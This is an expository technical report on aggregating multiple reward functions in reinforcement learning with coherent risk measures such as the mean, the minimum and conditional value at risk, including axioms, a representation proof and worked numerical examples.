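# Combining several reward functions with coherent risk measures: the minimum, the mean and conditional value at risk

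## Why one learner may face several reward functions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the learner, to act. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step the learner takes, and training changes the learner's behaviour to raise these numbers. Most of the theory assumes a single reward function, but many real tasks have several, because the people affected want different things, because the task has more than one criterion, or because nobody is sure which reward function describes the goal. The learner can still follow only one course of action, so someone must choose a rule for combining the rewards. The two familiar rules, taking the average and taking the worst case, belong to a family from mathematical finance called coherent risk measures. So does conditional value at risk (CVaR), which can be adjusted to give the average, the worst case or something in between.

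### Policies, scores and Pareto improvements

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every situation the learner may meet, the probability of each available action. Following a policy produces a path of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. The *return* of that path under a reward function $R_i$ is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Chance affects the path, so the usual measure of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return, the average over all the paths it might produce:

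$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

We call each of the $n$ reward functions an *objective*, and the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under objective $i$ its *score* $J_i(\pi)$. The *score vector* $(J_1(\pi), \dots, J_n(\pi))$ lists the policy's scores under all $n$ objectives, and higher scores are better.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives a simple example in which a software assistant must book one of four flights, with toy prices, for its owner, Alice. One reward function subtracts 9 points per hour and 1 per dollar, so it mainly rewards speed. The other subtracts 1 point per hour and 9 per dollar, which gives cheaper flights an advantage. Choosing a flight is a one-step policy, and each flight has a score vector with two entries, one from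 each reward function.

| Flight | Score, speed objective | Score, price objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar, 9 hours | −82 | −18 |
| 2 dollars, 5 hours | −47 | −23 |
| 6 dollars, 2 hours | −24 | −56 |
| 9 dollars, 1 hour | −18 | −82 |

Suppose a fifth flight costs 6 dollars and takes 5 hours. Its scores are −51 and −59, and switching to the flight that costs 2 dollars and takes 5 hours raises both. That switch is a *Pareto improvement*, which is a change of policy that raises at least one score and lowers none. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no Pareto improvement on it exists. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), a paper on training language models for several objectives at once, uses the term *Pareto front* for the set of score vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies. The four flights in the table are all Pareto-optimal because any switch among them raises one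 score and lowers the other.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* that a single reward function can rank any two policies, but a vector of scores, one for each reward function, gives only a partial ordering. To rank all policies, the designer needs a function that turns the vector into a single number for the learner to maximise. Hayes and colleagues call this a utility or scalarisation function; this report calls it an *operator*.

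### Where the objectives come from

The table of flights would look exactly the same in three rather different situations.

Suppose two colleagues must travel together, one short of time and the other short of money. The objectives then disagree because the travellers' interests conflict. A low score on either objective means that one of them is worse off, and learning more about them will not change that. Reservoir management, one of the cases Hayes and colleagues discuss, involves the same kind of conflict on a larger scale. Farmers downstream want the operator to store water through winter and spring for the irrigation season, while people on the shore want the lake kept low enough not to flood them. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) similarly argue in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that recommender systems must work for every user and not just on average.

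A system's single reward function may already merge several conflicting ones, and its developers may never have consciously chosen how to combine them. Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains against that reward model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this method treats conflicting judgments as noisy readings of one truth. If the annotators actually want different things, fitting one reward function amounts to holding a vote. In an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the reward function, they find that the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the answer to a randomly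 drawn alternative.

If Alice travels alone and cares about both time and money, the same numbers describe a trade-off within one task. No person loses out to another, and Alice can in principle say what an hour is worth to her. Language-model training has many such cases. *SAW* (2026), a paper on weighting rewards during training, lists correctness, formatting and safety as typical dimensions and describes the standard practice as a weighted sum with fixed weights. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026), a paper from Apple, uses 5 to 17 criteria per question in medicine and science. It criticises averaging because a high mark for correctness can hide a failure on safety or format, a fault it calls constraint neglect.

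Some criteria cannot be traded off against each other. *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner, 2026) studies the design of drug molecules for a protein that takes several shapes. A molecule may have to bind some of the shapes and avoid others, and one failure rules it out however well it does on the rest. A weighted sum cannot express that, since a large enough gain on one term always makes up for a loss on another. Someone also has to set the weights. Hayes and colleagues describe engineers who guess at a combination, look at the resulting behaviour and adjust. The engineers then make choices that, in the reservoir case, belong to a government.

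In the original story, Alice said she wanted the shortest flight but had usually taken cheaper ones. Here the assistant has two guesses about a single true goal, and their disagreement reflects uncertainty that more evidence can reduce. Krasheninnikov et al. want the assistant to keep considering a range of reward functions, including ones between the two guesses, and to check with Alice before it books. A low score also matters less here than it does for the two colleagues, because if the guess behind it is wrong, nobody is worse off.

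These situations can overlap (each criterion in the reservoir problem roughly represents a group of people), and a designer can't always tell which one applies. Averaging is sensible when the reward functions are noisy estimates of one true reward, but when they represent a real conflict between people, it lets the outcome be decided by what is convenient for the majority. Giving priority to the worst-served objective protects a minority in such a conflict, though it may only protect a wrong estimate if the reward functions are rival guesses.

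### Spread in scores and difference in ranking

*Disagreement* here means the spread of the scores that different objectives give to the same policy. The two scores differ by 64 points for the flight at 1 dollar and by 24 for the flight at 2 dollars. Disagreement in this sense can occur without a difference in how the objectives rank policies, and vice versa.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring the distance between reward functions, gives the two extreme cases. Multiplying a reward function by a large positive constant produces a function that is far from the original but ranks every policy identically. A reward function scaled down almost to nothing is nearly equal in value to its negative, but the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Similarly, if one objective gives three policies scores of 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 10, 20 and 30, the scores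 have a wide spread but the objectives do not conflict, because the last policy is best under both.

Two published studies measured disagreement between reward functions in different ways. Lee and colleagues took answers from a language model not yet tuned for helpfulness or harmlessness, scored them with one reward model for each quality, and counted how often the two models put a pair of answers in the same order. The orders matched for about 26% of pairs on two dialogue datasets, where chance would give 50%, so an answer that scored higher on one quality usually scored lower on the other. For summaries, with one reward model for quality and one for faithfulness to the source, the figure was 43.6%, much closer to chance. Montero and colleagues rescaled each criterion to a common mean and variance across the sampled answers, then took the standard deviation across criteria for each answer.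 Under plain averaging, this spread stayed at about 0.6 over training for all three model sizes they tried. Because the rescaling had removed differences of unit, the spread came from answers doing relatively well on some criteria and badly on others.

An operator that combines reward functions uses only their numerical scores. If the scores under one objective are always lower than the scores under another, the worst-case rule depends only on the lower objective, even if the gap comes only from the choice of unit.

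### Three operators and their sign

The *mean* returns the average of the scores, and the *minimum operator* returns the lowest score. *CVaR* returns the average over the worst-scoring fraction of the objectives, and the *tail share* $\alpha$ sets that fraction. With ten objectives and an $\alpha$ of 0.3, it averages the lowest three scores. Among the flights, the one at 2 dollars and 5 hours has both the highest mean, −35, and the highest minimum, −47.

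Much of the literature has the signs the other way round. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, for instance, write every objective as a loss to minimise. With $\ell_i(\pi) = -J_i(\pi)$,

$$\max_i \ell_i(\pi) = -\min_i J_i(\pi),$$

so the maximum over losses and the minimum over scores are one and the same operator. The level of CVaR can flip as well. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024) a higher level $\lambda$ means more aversion to risk, and $\lambda = 0.9$ there corresponds to a tail share of 0.1. Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner count in the same direction as $\alpha$, and their level of 1 gives back the ordinary weighted average.

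Some authors use regret instead of loss. A policy's regret under an objective is the best score any policy achieves under that objective, minus the policy's own score. For the flights, the best score is −18 under both objectives, so regret is the loss minus 18 and the choice does not change. When the best scores differ between objectives, the policy with the smallest maximum regret may not be the one with the highest minimum score.

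When the objectives are written as losses or regrets, the operators can also be read as rules for weighing evidence, with each loss measuring the strength of one objective's evidence against a policy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten reward models judging a suspect answer, which eight rate highly and two flag as bad. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the suspect answer has a loss of 1 under each of the eight models and 9 under each of the other two, while a duller answer has a loss of 3 under all ten. Under the maximum, the suspect answer's loss is 9, so it is rejected, as it would be if only one model had flagged it. Its mean loss is 2.6, so under the mean it is preferred to the duller answer. CVaR with a tail share of one half averages the five largest losses, which gives 4.2, so the suspect answer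 is rejected. If only one model had flagged it, the same CVaR would have been 2.6 and the answer would have been accepted.

Reading the reward functions as evidence works best when they are rival guesses, because each reward model is then imperfect evidence about the same underlying fact. It works less well when they represent different people, because a farmer's loss is itself a fact rather than evidence of one, and it is still a loss if other people gain.

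### How much harm may gains elsewhere buy?

A Pareto improvement always raises the mean and never lowers the minimum or CVaR, though those two may stay the same if the gain goes to an objective that is already doing well. The operators can rank policies differently when a change helps some objectives and hurts others. Lee and colleagues prove a lemma that shows how far apart the mean and the minimum can be when users weight the objectives differently. Compared with a cautious policy, a rival policy gives $\Delta$ more to the majority of users and $\Delta$ less to a minority of share $\varepsilon$ who scored no higher than the majority under the cautious policy. The average then changes by $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\Delta$, which is a gain whenever the minority is smaller than half, and the lowest score falls by $\Delta$. With a minority of one tenth and $\Delta = 5$, the mean rises by 4 and the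 minimum falls by 5.

Choosing an operator means deciding how far gains on some objectives can offset losses on others. Under the mean, a one-point gain on any objective offsets a one-point loss on any other. Under the minimum, no gain elsewhere can offset a drop in the lowest score, but the minimum also favors raising the lowest score from 3 to 4 even if another falls from 100 to 4. Neither rule is obviously right. With CVaR, the tradeoff depends on the tail share.

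## What makes an operator coherent

The mean, the minimum and CVaR allow very different trades between objectives, but all three satisfy the same four conditions. These conditions come from finance. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have when a position's future value depends on which state of the world occurs. They called any measure with all four properties *coherent*, then examined existing methods, including the rules of American securities regulators.

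With $n$ possible states, a position is a list of $n$ numbers, its value in each state. A policy's score vector is also a list of $n$ numbers, so a formula that rates positions can also rate policies, but the reasons for using it may not apply to them. Only one of the states will occur, whereas the choice of flight affects both of two colleagues who travel together.

### The axioms in terms of scores

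*Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (Gangwani and Sinha, 2026) gives the axioms for rewards instead of losses, so they apply directly to score vectors. Below, $x$ and $y$ are score vectors and $\rho(x)$ is the rating that the operator $\rho$ gives $x$.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning for objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if $x_i \le y_i$ for every $i$, then $\rho(x) \le \rho(y)$ | A policy that does at least as well under every objective gets at least as high a rating |
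| Shift | $\rho(x_1 + c, \dots, x_n + c) = \rho(x) + c$ | Adding $c$ points to every score adds $c$ to the rating |
| Scaling | $\rho(tx) = t\rho(x)$ for $t > 0$ | Doubling every score doubles the rating |
| Superadditivity | $\rho(x + y) \ge \rho(x) + \rho(y)$ | Two score vectors added together rate at least as high as the sum of their separate ratings |

Gangwani and Sinha list concavity in place of superadditivity. An operator is concave if, for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

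$$\rho(\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y) \ge \lambda \rho(x) + (1-\lambda)\rho(y).$$

Concavity and superadditivity are equivalent for an operator that satisfies scaling. Without scaling, an operator can be concave but not superadditive.

### Which operators pass

| Operator | Monotonicity | Shift | Scaling | Superadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimum | yes | yes | yes | yes |
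| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximum | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Median | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mean minus variance | no | yes | no | no |
| Soft minimum | yes | yes | no | no |
| Power means between the minimum and the mean | yes | no | yes | yes |

The score vectors (0, 3, 3) and (3, 3, 0) add up to (3, 6, 3). The mean is 2 for each vector and 4 for their sum. The minimum is 0 for each and 3 for the sum. CVaR with a tail share of two thirds averages the two lowest scores, which gives 1.5 for each and 3 for the sum. All three operators satisfy superadditivity here, because the value for the sum is at least as large as the two separate values added together. The median fails because it is 3 for all three vectors, and superadditivity requires at least 6 for the sum. The maximum fails on (1, 0) and (0, 1), because it is 1 for each and also 1 for their sum, (1, 1).

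Value at risk, a measure banks often use, can fail in the same way as the median. Both are quantiles, and value at risk is the loss that a position will stay within with a chosen probability. Kisiala (2015), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk*, explains that value at risk can violate the loss version of superadditivity when losses are not normally distributed, while CVaR is coherent for any loss distribution.

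A designer might penalize disagreement between the reward functions by subtracting the variance of the scores from their mean. The vector (0, 10) has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it gets −20, while (0, 0) gets 0. The operator therefore prefers a policy that scores 0 on both objectives to one that scores 10 points higher on one and the same on the other.

The *soft minimum*, or entropic operator, replaces the sharp minimum with a smooth formula:

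$$\rho_\gamma(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\gamma x_i}\right), \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

The soft minimum approaches the mean as $\gamma$ goes to 0 and the minimum as $\gamma$ grows. With $\gamma = 1$, its value is about 0.57 for (0, 2) and about 0.68 for (0, 4), where scaling would require 1.13. This can change which policy wins, because changing the unit of the scores has the same effect on the ranking as changing $\gamma$. For example, the soft minimum ranks (0.8, 0.8) above (0, 2). In a unit a hundred times as large, the same scores become (0.008, 0.008) and (0, 0.02), and the second vector ranks higher, with a value of about 0.00995 against 0.008.

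A *power mean* raises each score to a power $p$, averages the results and takes the $p$-th root. It gives the ordinary mean at $p = 1$, the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $p$ goes to minus infinity. Between the minimum and the mean, power means pass every test except the shift axiom. Adding 4 to both scores in (1, 16) should raise the result by 4, but it raises the geometric mean from 4 to 10. The geometric mean therefore ranks (5, 5) above (1, 16), but ranks (9, 9) below (5, 20) after 4 is added to every score. These power means also need positive scores. The flights all have negative scores, so a designer would first have to add a constant to them, and the result could depend on its size.

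CVaR, the soft minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance look unrelated, but they are members of one family, the *optimized certainty equivalents*. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, write the family in reward form, which for $n$ equally weighted scores is

$$\rho_u(x) = \sup_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n u(x_i - \eta)\right\}.$$

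The formula credits the policy with a reference level $\eta$, uses a function $u$ to value each score's distance above or below $\eta$, and maximizes the total over $\eta$. For CVaR, $u(t) = \min(0, t)/\alpha$, so a shortfall is multiplied by $1/\alpha$ and a surplus counts for nothing. For the soft minimum, $u(t) = (1 - e^{-\gamma t})/\gamma$. For the mean minus $\kappa$ times the variance, $u(t) = t - \kappa t^2$, a downward parabola, so a large enough surplus counts against the policy.

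Few optimized certainty equivalents are coherent. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) cites an earlier theorem that only the mean, CVaR and weighted averages of the two satisfy both monotonicity and scaling.

### From financial positions to groups of people

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, applied the axioms to classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories and may make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. They compute a classifier's average loss within each group and call the classifier perfectly fair if the averages are equal. A classifier could meet that standard by being equally bad for everyone, so they minimise the mean of the group losses plus a measure of how far the losses deviate from each other.

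Their list has seven axioms. Five of them, stated for losses, define coherence: convexity, scaling, monotonicity, the shift axiom and a technical condition about limits. The sixth, *law invariance*, requires the rating to depend only on the distribution of losses, not on which group has which loss. The last, *aversity*, requires the combined loss to exceed the mean whenever the group losses differ. This excludes the mean, which is coherent but adds no penalty for deviation. The practical reason for such a requirement, given in the survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), is that a model trained on the plain average may perform very unevenly across subgroups.

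Williamson and Menon take a test for safe spread penalties from the risk literature. In terms of scores, the mean minus a penalty is monotone exactly when the penalty never exceeds the gap between the mean score and the lowest score. For the scores (0, 10), the gap is 5, so the variance, 25, is too large a penalty, while the standard deviation, 5, just passes. With $n$ equally weighted objectives, the penalty can be at most $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ times the standard deviation, a multiple of 1 for two objectives and one third for ten. Williamson and Menon exclude the standard deviation because, they say, it breaks convexity. This seems to be a mistake, since the standard deviation is convex and too large a multiple of it breaks monotonicity instead.

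The same check applies to a wider class of penalties. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) studies convex measures of unfairness that do not depend on who gets which outcome, do not change when every outcome shifts by the same amount, and scale with the outcomes. Subtracting any of them from the mean gives an operator that satisfies shift, scaling and superadditivity, so only monotonicity needs to be checked.

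Gangwani and Sinha give a penalty that always passes. The *mean-semideviation* counts only the scores below the mean:

$$\rho(x) = \bar{x} - \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0, \bar{x} - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean score. With $\gamma = 1$ it rates (0, 10) at 2.5. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) likewise penalises deviation from the average, to keep the units of a system at similar levels of risk, and *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) does so for fairness in classification.

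In their experiments, Williamson and Menon applied CVaR to the group losses. They trained linear classifiers on a synthetic dataset and on census data with gender as the group, using nine CVaR levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Their level is one minus the tail share, so higher levels put more weight on the worse-off group. Across 100 random splits of the data, higher levels increased overall errors and narrowed the gap between the groups' true positive rates. The trade-off was about as good as that of an existing fairness method. With two equally weighted groups, every level from 0.5 upwards gives the same objective, the loss of the worse-off group, so the nine levels give only five distinct objectives.

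### Whether the financial reasons survive

Of the coherence axioms, monotonicity carries over best from finance to combining objectives. An investor has no reason to call a position riskier if it pays at least as much in every state. With objectives, the axiom means that a Pareto improvement never lowers the rating, which is reasonable whether the objectives represent people, criteria or rival guesses. A strict egalitarian could still object, preferring that two people both have 0 rather than one having 0 and the other 10.

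In finance, the justification for the shift axiom depends on cash. Blier-Wong and colleagues interpret a risk measure as the capital that an institution must hold against a loss, so a sure extra loss of $c$ requires exactly $c$ more capital. This justification does not carry over to reward points, because nobody can hand the same number of them to a farmer and to a resident on the lake shore. Williamson and Menon argue instead that adding a constant to every loss leaves the unfairness unchanged. This is convincing when the zero point is arbitrary. If zero marks the level below which a person cannot live, however, the difference between 1 and 16 may matter more than the difference between 101 and 116, and a designer has a good reason to use a power mean.

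Scaling was controversial in finance too. The later theory of *convex* risk measures drops it, because a position ten times as large can be more than ten times as hard to sell. Policies have no size in this sense. Williamson and Menon defend scaling on the grounds that multiplying the loss by a constant only changes its units, which should not change which classifier is best. They call the axiom desirable but not essential. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, read it more strongly, as the claim that ten times the prediction error is ten times as bad. That is harder to accept when the errors affect people, since an error ten times as large may do far more than ten times the harm. The argument from units also applies only when all the objectives are rescaled together. Changing the unit of a single objective can alter the choice under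 any of these operators, including the mean.

Superadditivity needs the most reinterpretation. In finance, it means that an investor who diversifies by holding two positions together should face no more risk than the sum of their separate risks. Adding two score vectors makes sense if the same people use two services and their rewards add up, but a learner normally follows only one policy.

If an operator is concave, choosing between two policies by a coin toss at the start gives a mixed policy rated at least as high as the average of their ratings. This holds because scores are expected returns, so the mixed policy's score vector is the average of the other two. The maximum is not concave, since it rates (1, 0) and (0, 1) at 1 each but their even mixture at one half. It therefore favours serving one objective fully over any compromise.

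Gangwani and Sinha have an example with the same numbers. A player chooses between two actions. One yields 1 in the first of two cases and 0 in the second, and the other does the reverse. The probability of the first case may be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the player values a choice by its lowest expected payoff over that range. Either action alone is worth 0.3, but tossing a fair coin between them is worth 0.5. For two travellers, the coin would even out the expected scores, but one of them would still end up with the worse flight.

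Williamson and Menon also defend superadditivity with an argument about reporting. Suppose three groups have losses of 5, 5 and 0, and an auditor summarises them by the median, which is 5. If the auditor splits the same losses into two reports, (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0), both medians are 0 and neither report shows a problem. With an operator that satisfies the axiom, splitting the losses cannot make their total look smaller. The argument applies to any objective, but it matters most where someone benefits from making the figures look good.

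### Coherence as a lowest weighted average

The four axioms leave a very specific kind of operator. For $n$ objectives, $\rho$ is coherent if and only if there is a closed convex set $W$ of weightings, each with non-negative weights that sum to 1, such that

$$\rho(x) = \min_{w \in W} \sum_{i=1}^n w_i x_i.$$

The operator computes a weighted average for every weighting in its *weight set* $W$ and returns the average least favourable to the policy. Artzner and colleagues described the weightings as scenarios, each assigning probabilities to the states.

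Such an operator is coherent. Raising scores cannot lower a weighted average with non-negative weights. Because the weights sum to 1, adding $c$ to every score adds $c$ to every average. Multiplying every score by a positive constant multiplies every average by the same constant. For superadditivity, the weighting that gives $x + y$ its lowest average gives $x$ and $y$ averages of at least $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, so $\rho(x + y)$ is at least $\rho(x) + \rho(y)$.

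The converse takes a little more work. Given a coherent operator $\rho$, let $W$ contain every vector $w$ such that $\sum w_i y_i \ge \rho(y)$ for all score vectors $y$. Each $y$ contributes one linear inequality, so $W$ is closed and convex. Its members are proper weightings:

- Scaling gives $\rho(0) = 0$. By monotonicity, the vector with a 1 for objective $i$ and 0 elsewhere then has a rating of at least 0, so $w_i \ge 0$.
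- By the shift axiom, the vectors $(1, \dots, 1)$ and $(-1, \dots, -1)$ have ratings of 1 and −1. The first makes the sum of the weights at least 1 and the second makes it at most 1.

By construction, no weighting in $W$ gives $x$ an average below $\rho(x)$. It remains to find one that gives exactly $\rho(x)$. Since $\rho$ is concave, some linear function touches it at $x$ and lies nowhere below it, which means that for some vector $w$ and all $y$,

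$$\rho(y) \le \rho(x) + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i (y_i - x_i).$$

Setting $y = 2x$ gives $\rho(x) \le \sum w_i x_i$, and setting $y = 0$ gives the opposite inequality, so $\rho(x) = \sum w_i x_i$. Substituting this back gives $\rho(y) \le \sum w_i y_i$ for every $y$, so $w$ is in $W$, which completes the proof. With infinitely many outcomes, Gangwani and Sinha's version of the theorem also requires a continuity condition.

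The weight set of the mean contains a single weighting, $1/n$ for every objective. The weight set of the minimum contains all possible weightings, because the least favourable one puts all its weight on the lowest score. For CVaR with tail share $\alpha$,

$$W_\alpha = \left\{ w : 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \; \sum_{i=1}^n w_i = 1 \right\}.$$

The least favourable weighting gives the lowest score as much weight as the cap allows, then the next lowest, and so on until the weights sum to 1. With three objectives, the possible weightings form a triangle, and each corner puts full weight on one objective. The minimum allows every weighting in the triangle, while the mean allows only the equal weighting at its centre. CVaR with a tail share of two thirds has a cap of one half, so it allows the weightings in the smaller triangle whose corners are the midpoints of the sides.

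Li and colleagues interpret CVaR's weightings as subpopulations. If a group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population, each member's weight within the group is at most $1/\alpha$ times their weight in the population. CVaR is therefore the average for the worst-served group of at least that size, even if nobody identified the group in advance. They applied this to models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, using data on 4,788 patients. The loss for the worst 5% was as much as six times the average.

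Weight sets also show how cautious a spread penalty is. Under the mean-semideviation, an objective's weight is always less than twice its equal share. With ten objectives and the strongest allowed penalty, the largest possible weight is 0.19, compared with 1 under the minimum. A low score for one objective among many therefore changes the rating only slightly.

A coherent operator can still give an objective little or no weight. Its weight set may consist of a single lopsided weighting, such as 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on formatting, or even full weight on one person. In both cases the operator satisfies all four axioms.

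### Anonymity and weights by rank

*Anonymity* requires the rating to stay the same when the scores are shuffled among the objectives. For equally weighted objectives, it is the same as law invariance. In finance, the condition is justified because the probabilities are known, and two positions with the same distribution of payoffs carry the same risk. Objectives have no such probabilities, so the condition needs a separate justification. It is attractive when each objective is a person, because a person's identity should not affect the rating, as Williamson and Menon argue for groups. It is often wrong for criteria, because a designer may have good reason to put safety above formatting. For rival guesses, it means treating all of them as equally credible, but the flight assistant might reasonably trust what Alice said more than her past bookings.

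Anonymity turns weights on objectives into weights on ranks. If a weight set contains a weighting, it must now contain every rearrangement of it. The least favourable rearrangement pairs the largest weight with the lowest score, the next largest with the next lowest, and so on. Writing $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ for the sorted scores, each weighting and its rearrangements together produce a *rank-weighted average*

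$$\sum_{k=1}^n w_k x_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^n w_k = 1.$$

Economists call these averages generalised Gini welfare functions. For three people, the ordinary Gini index gives weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, starting with the worst off. Decision theorists use the broader term *ordered weighted average*, which also allows weights that rise with rank. The median of three scores has weights 0, 1 and 0, from lowest score to highest, and the maximum has 0, 0 and 1. Both fail superadditivity because they give a higher score more weight than a lower one.

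Every rank-weighted average with non-increasing weights is a mixture of CVaRs. CVaR with tail share $k/n$ is the average of the $k$ lowest scores, so, with $w_{n+1} = 0$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^n w_k x_{(k)} = \sum_{k=1}^n k(w_k - w_{k+1})\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{k/n}(x).$$

The coefficients on the right are non-negative and sum to 1. For example, rank weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.2 times the minimum, plus 0.2 times the average of the two lowest scores, plus 0.6 times the mean. For the scores 1, 4 and 10, both calculations give 3.7.

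A weight set may contain several weightings that are not rearrangements of each other, so an anonymous coherent operator is, in general, the lowest of several mixtures of CVaRs. This form is called the *Kusuoka representation*, after a 2001 theorem about financial risk measures. Li and colleagues reach the same form by averaging the worst-case loss over several subpopulation sizes and then taking the worst of a set of such averages.

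Reducing the operator to a single rank-weighted average requires one more axiom. If two score vectors rank the objectives in the same order, the rating of their sum must equal the sum of their ratings. In finance, the reason for this axiom is that two positions that do badly in the same states cannot hedge each other. Similarly, combining two policies that leave the same people worst off does not compensate those people.

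Choosing CVaR in particular needs a further argument. Blier-Wong and colleagues single it out with a set of axioms that includes *fair-coin compensation*. In terms of scores, suppose two groups of equal size are combined, and the same number of points can be moved from every member of one to every member of the other. The axiom requires that, with the best transfer, the combined group's rating equals the average of the two separate ratings. Take groups with scores (0, 2) and (4, 6) and a tail share of one half. Their CVaRs are 0 and 4. A transfer of 2 points from the second group to the first produces scores of 2, 4, 2 and 4, whose CVaR is 2, as the axiom requires. An average of two CVaRs with different tail shares, neither of them the plain mean, violates the axiom. The axiom is natural for institutions that can pay each other, but rewards are rarely transferable, so it gives little reason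 to prefer CVaR to other rank-weighted averages when the entries are objectives. A simpler, practical reason is that CVaR requires the designer to choose only the tail share, while a general rank-weighted average requires $n - 1$ numbers.

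## How the tail share of CVaR limits disagreement

The tail share $\alpha$ determines how many objectives a policy can score poorly on, and how poorly, before the learner switches to a policy with less disagreement among the objectives. It also determines how much a single faulty objective can change the result.

### Three formulas for the same value

Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$. If $\alpha n$ is a whole number, CVaR is the average of the $\alpha n$ lowest scores. Otherwise, let $k$ be $\alpha n$ rounded down. CVaR then counts the $k$ lowest scores in full and the next one in part:

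$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_{(i)} + (\alpha n - k)\,x_{(k+1)}\right].$$

For the scores 4, 8, 8, 9 and 9 and a tail share of 0.3, the tail contains $\alpha n = 1.5$ scores. The 4 counts in full and one 8 counts half, so CVaR is 8/1.5, or 5.33. The common description of CVaR as the average of everything at or below the $\alpha$-quantile is only right for continuous distributions. Here the quantile is 8, so that average would include both 8s in full and give 6.67. The finance paper *Expected Shortfall* corrects for this by subtracting the part of the tail that exceeds $\alpha$.

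Rockafellar and Uryasev, two specialists in optimization, found a formula that needs no sorting. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, state it for losses. For scores it is the CVaR case of the optimized certainty equivalents:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(x) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0, \eta - x_i)\right\}.$$

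Raising $\eta$ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts $1/(\alpha n)$ of it for every score below $\eta$. The total increases as long as fewer than $\alpha n$ scores are below $\eta$, so the best $\eta$ is $x_{(k+1)}$. Substituting this $\eta$ gives the tail average. In the example, $\eta = 8$ and the formula gives $8 - 4/1.5 = 5.33$.

The third formula is the lowest weighted average over CVaR's weight set, in which no weight exceeds the *weight cap*, the smaller of $1/(\alpha n)$ and 1. The average is lowest when the $k$ lowest scores each get the full cap and the next lowest gets the remaining weight, so it equals the tail average.

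The last two formulas bound each other. For any $\eta$ and any allowed weighting $w$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i x_i = \eta - \sum_{i=1}^n w_i(\eta - x_i) \ge \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0, \eta - x_i).$$

Any guess at $\eta$ therefore gives a value no higher than CVaR, and any allowed weighting gives a value no lower.

### Five stakeholders and three policies

Suppose five stakeholders score three policies from 0 to 10.

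| Policy | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 9, 9, 8, 8, 4 | 7.6 | 1.9 |

Policy A has the highest mean and the most disagreement, and policy B has the lowest mean and the least. Their CVaRs depend on the tail share as follows.

| Tail share | Weight cap | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | B |
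| 0.3 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | B and C |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | C |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 6.67 | 5.67 | 6.67 | A and C |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 5.75 | 7.25 | A |
| 1 | 0.2 | 8 | 5.8 | 7.6 | A |

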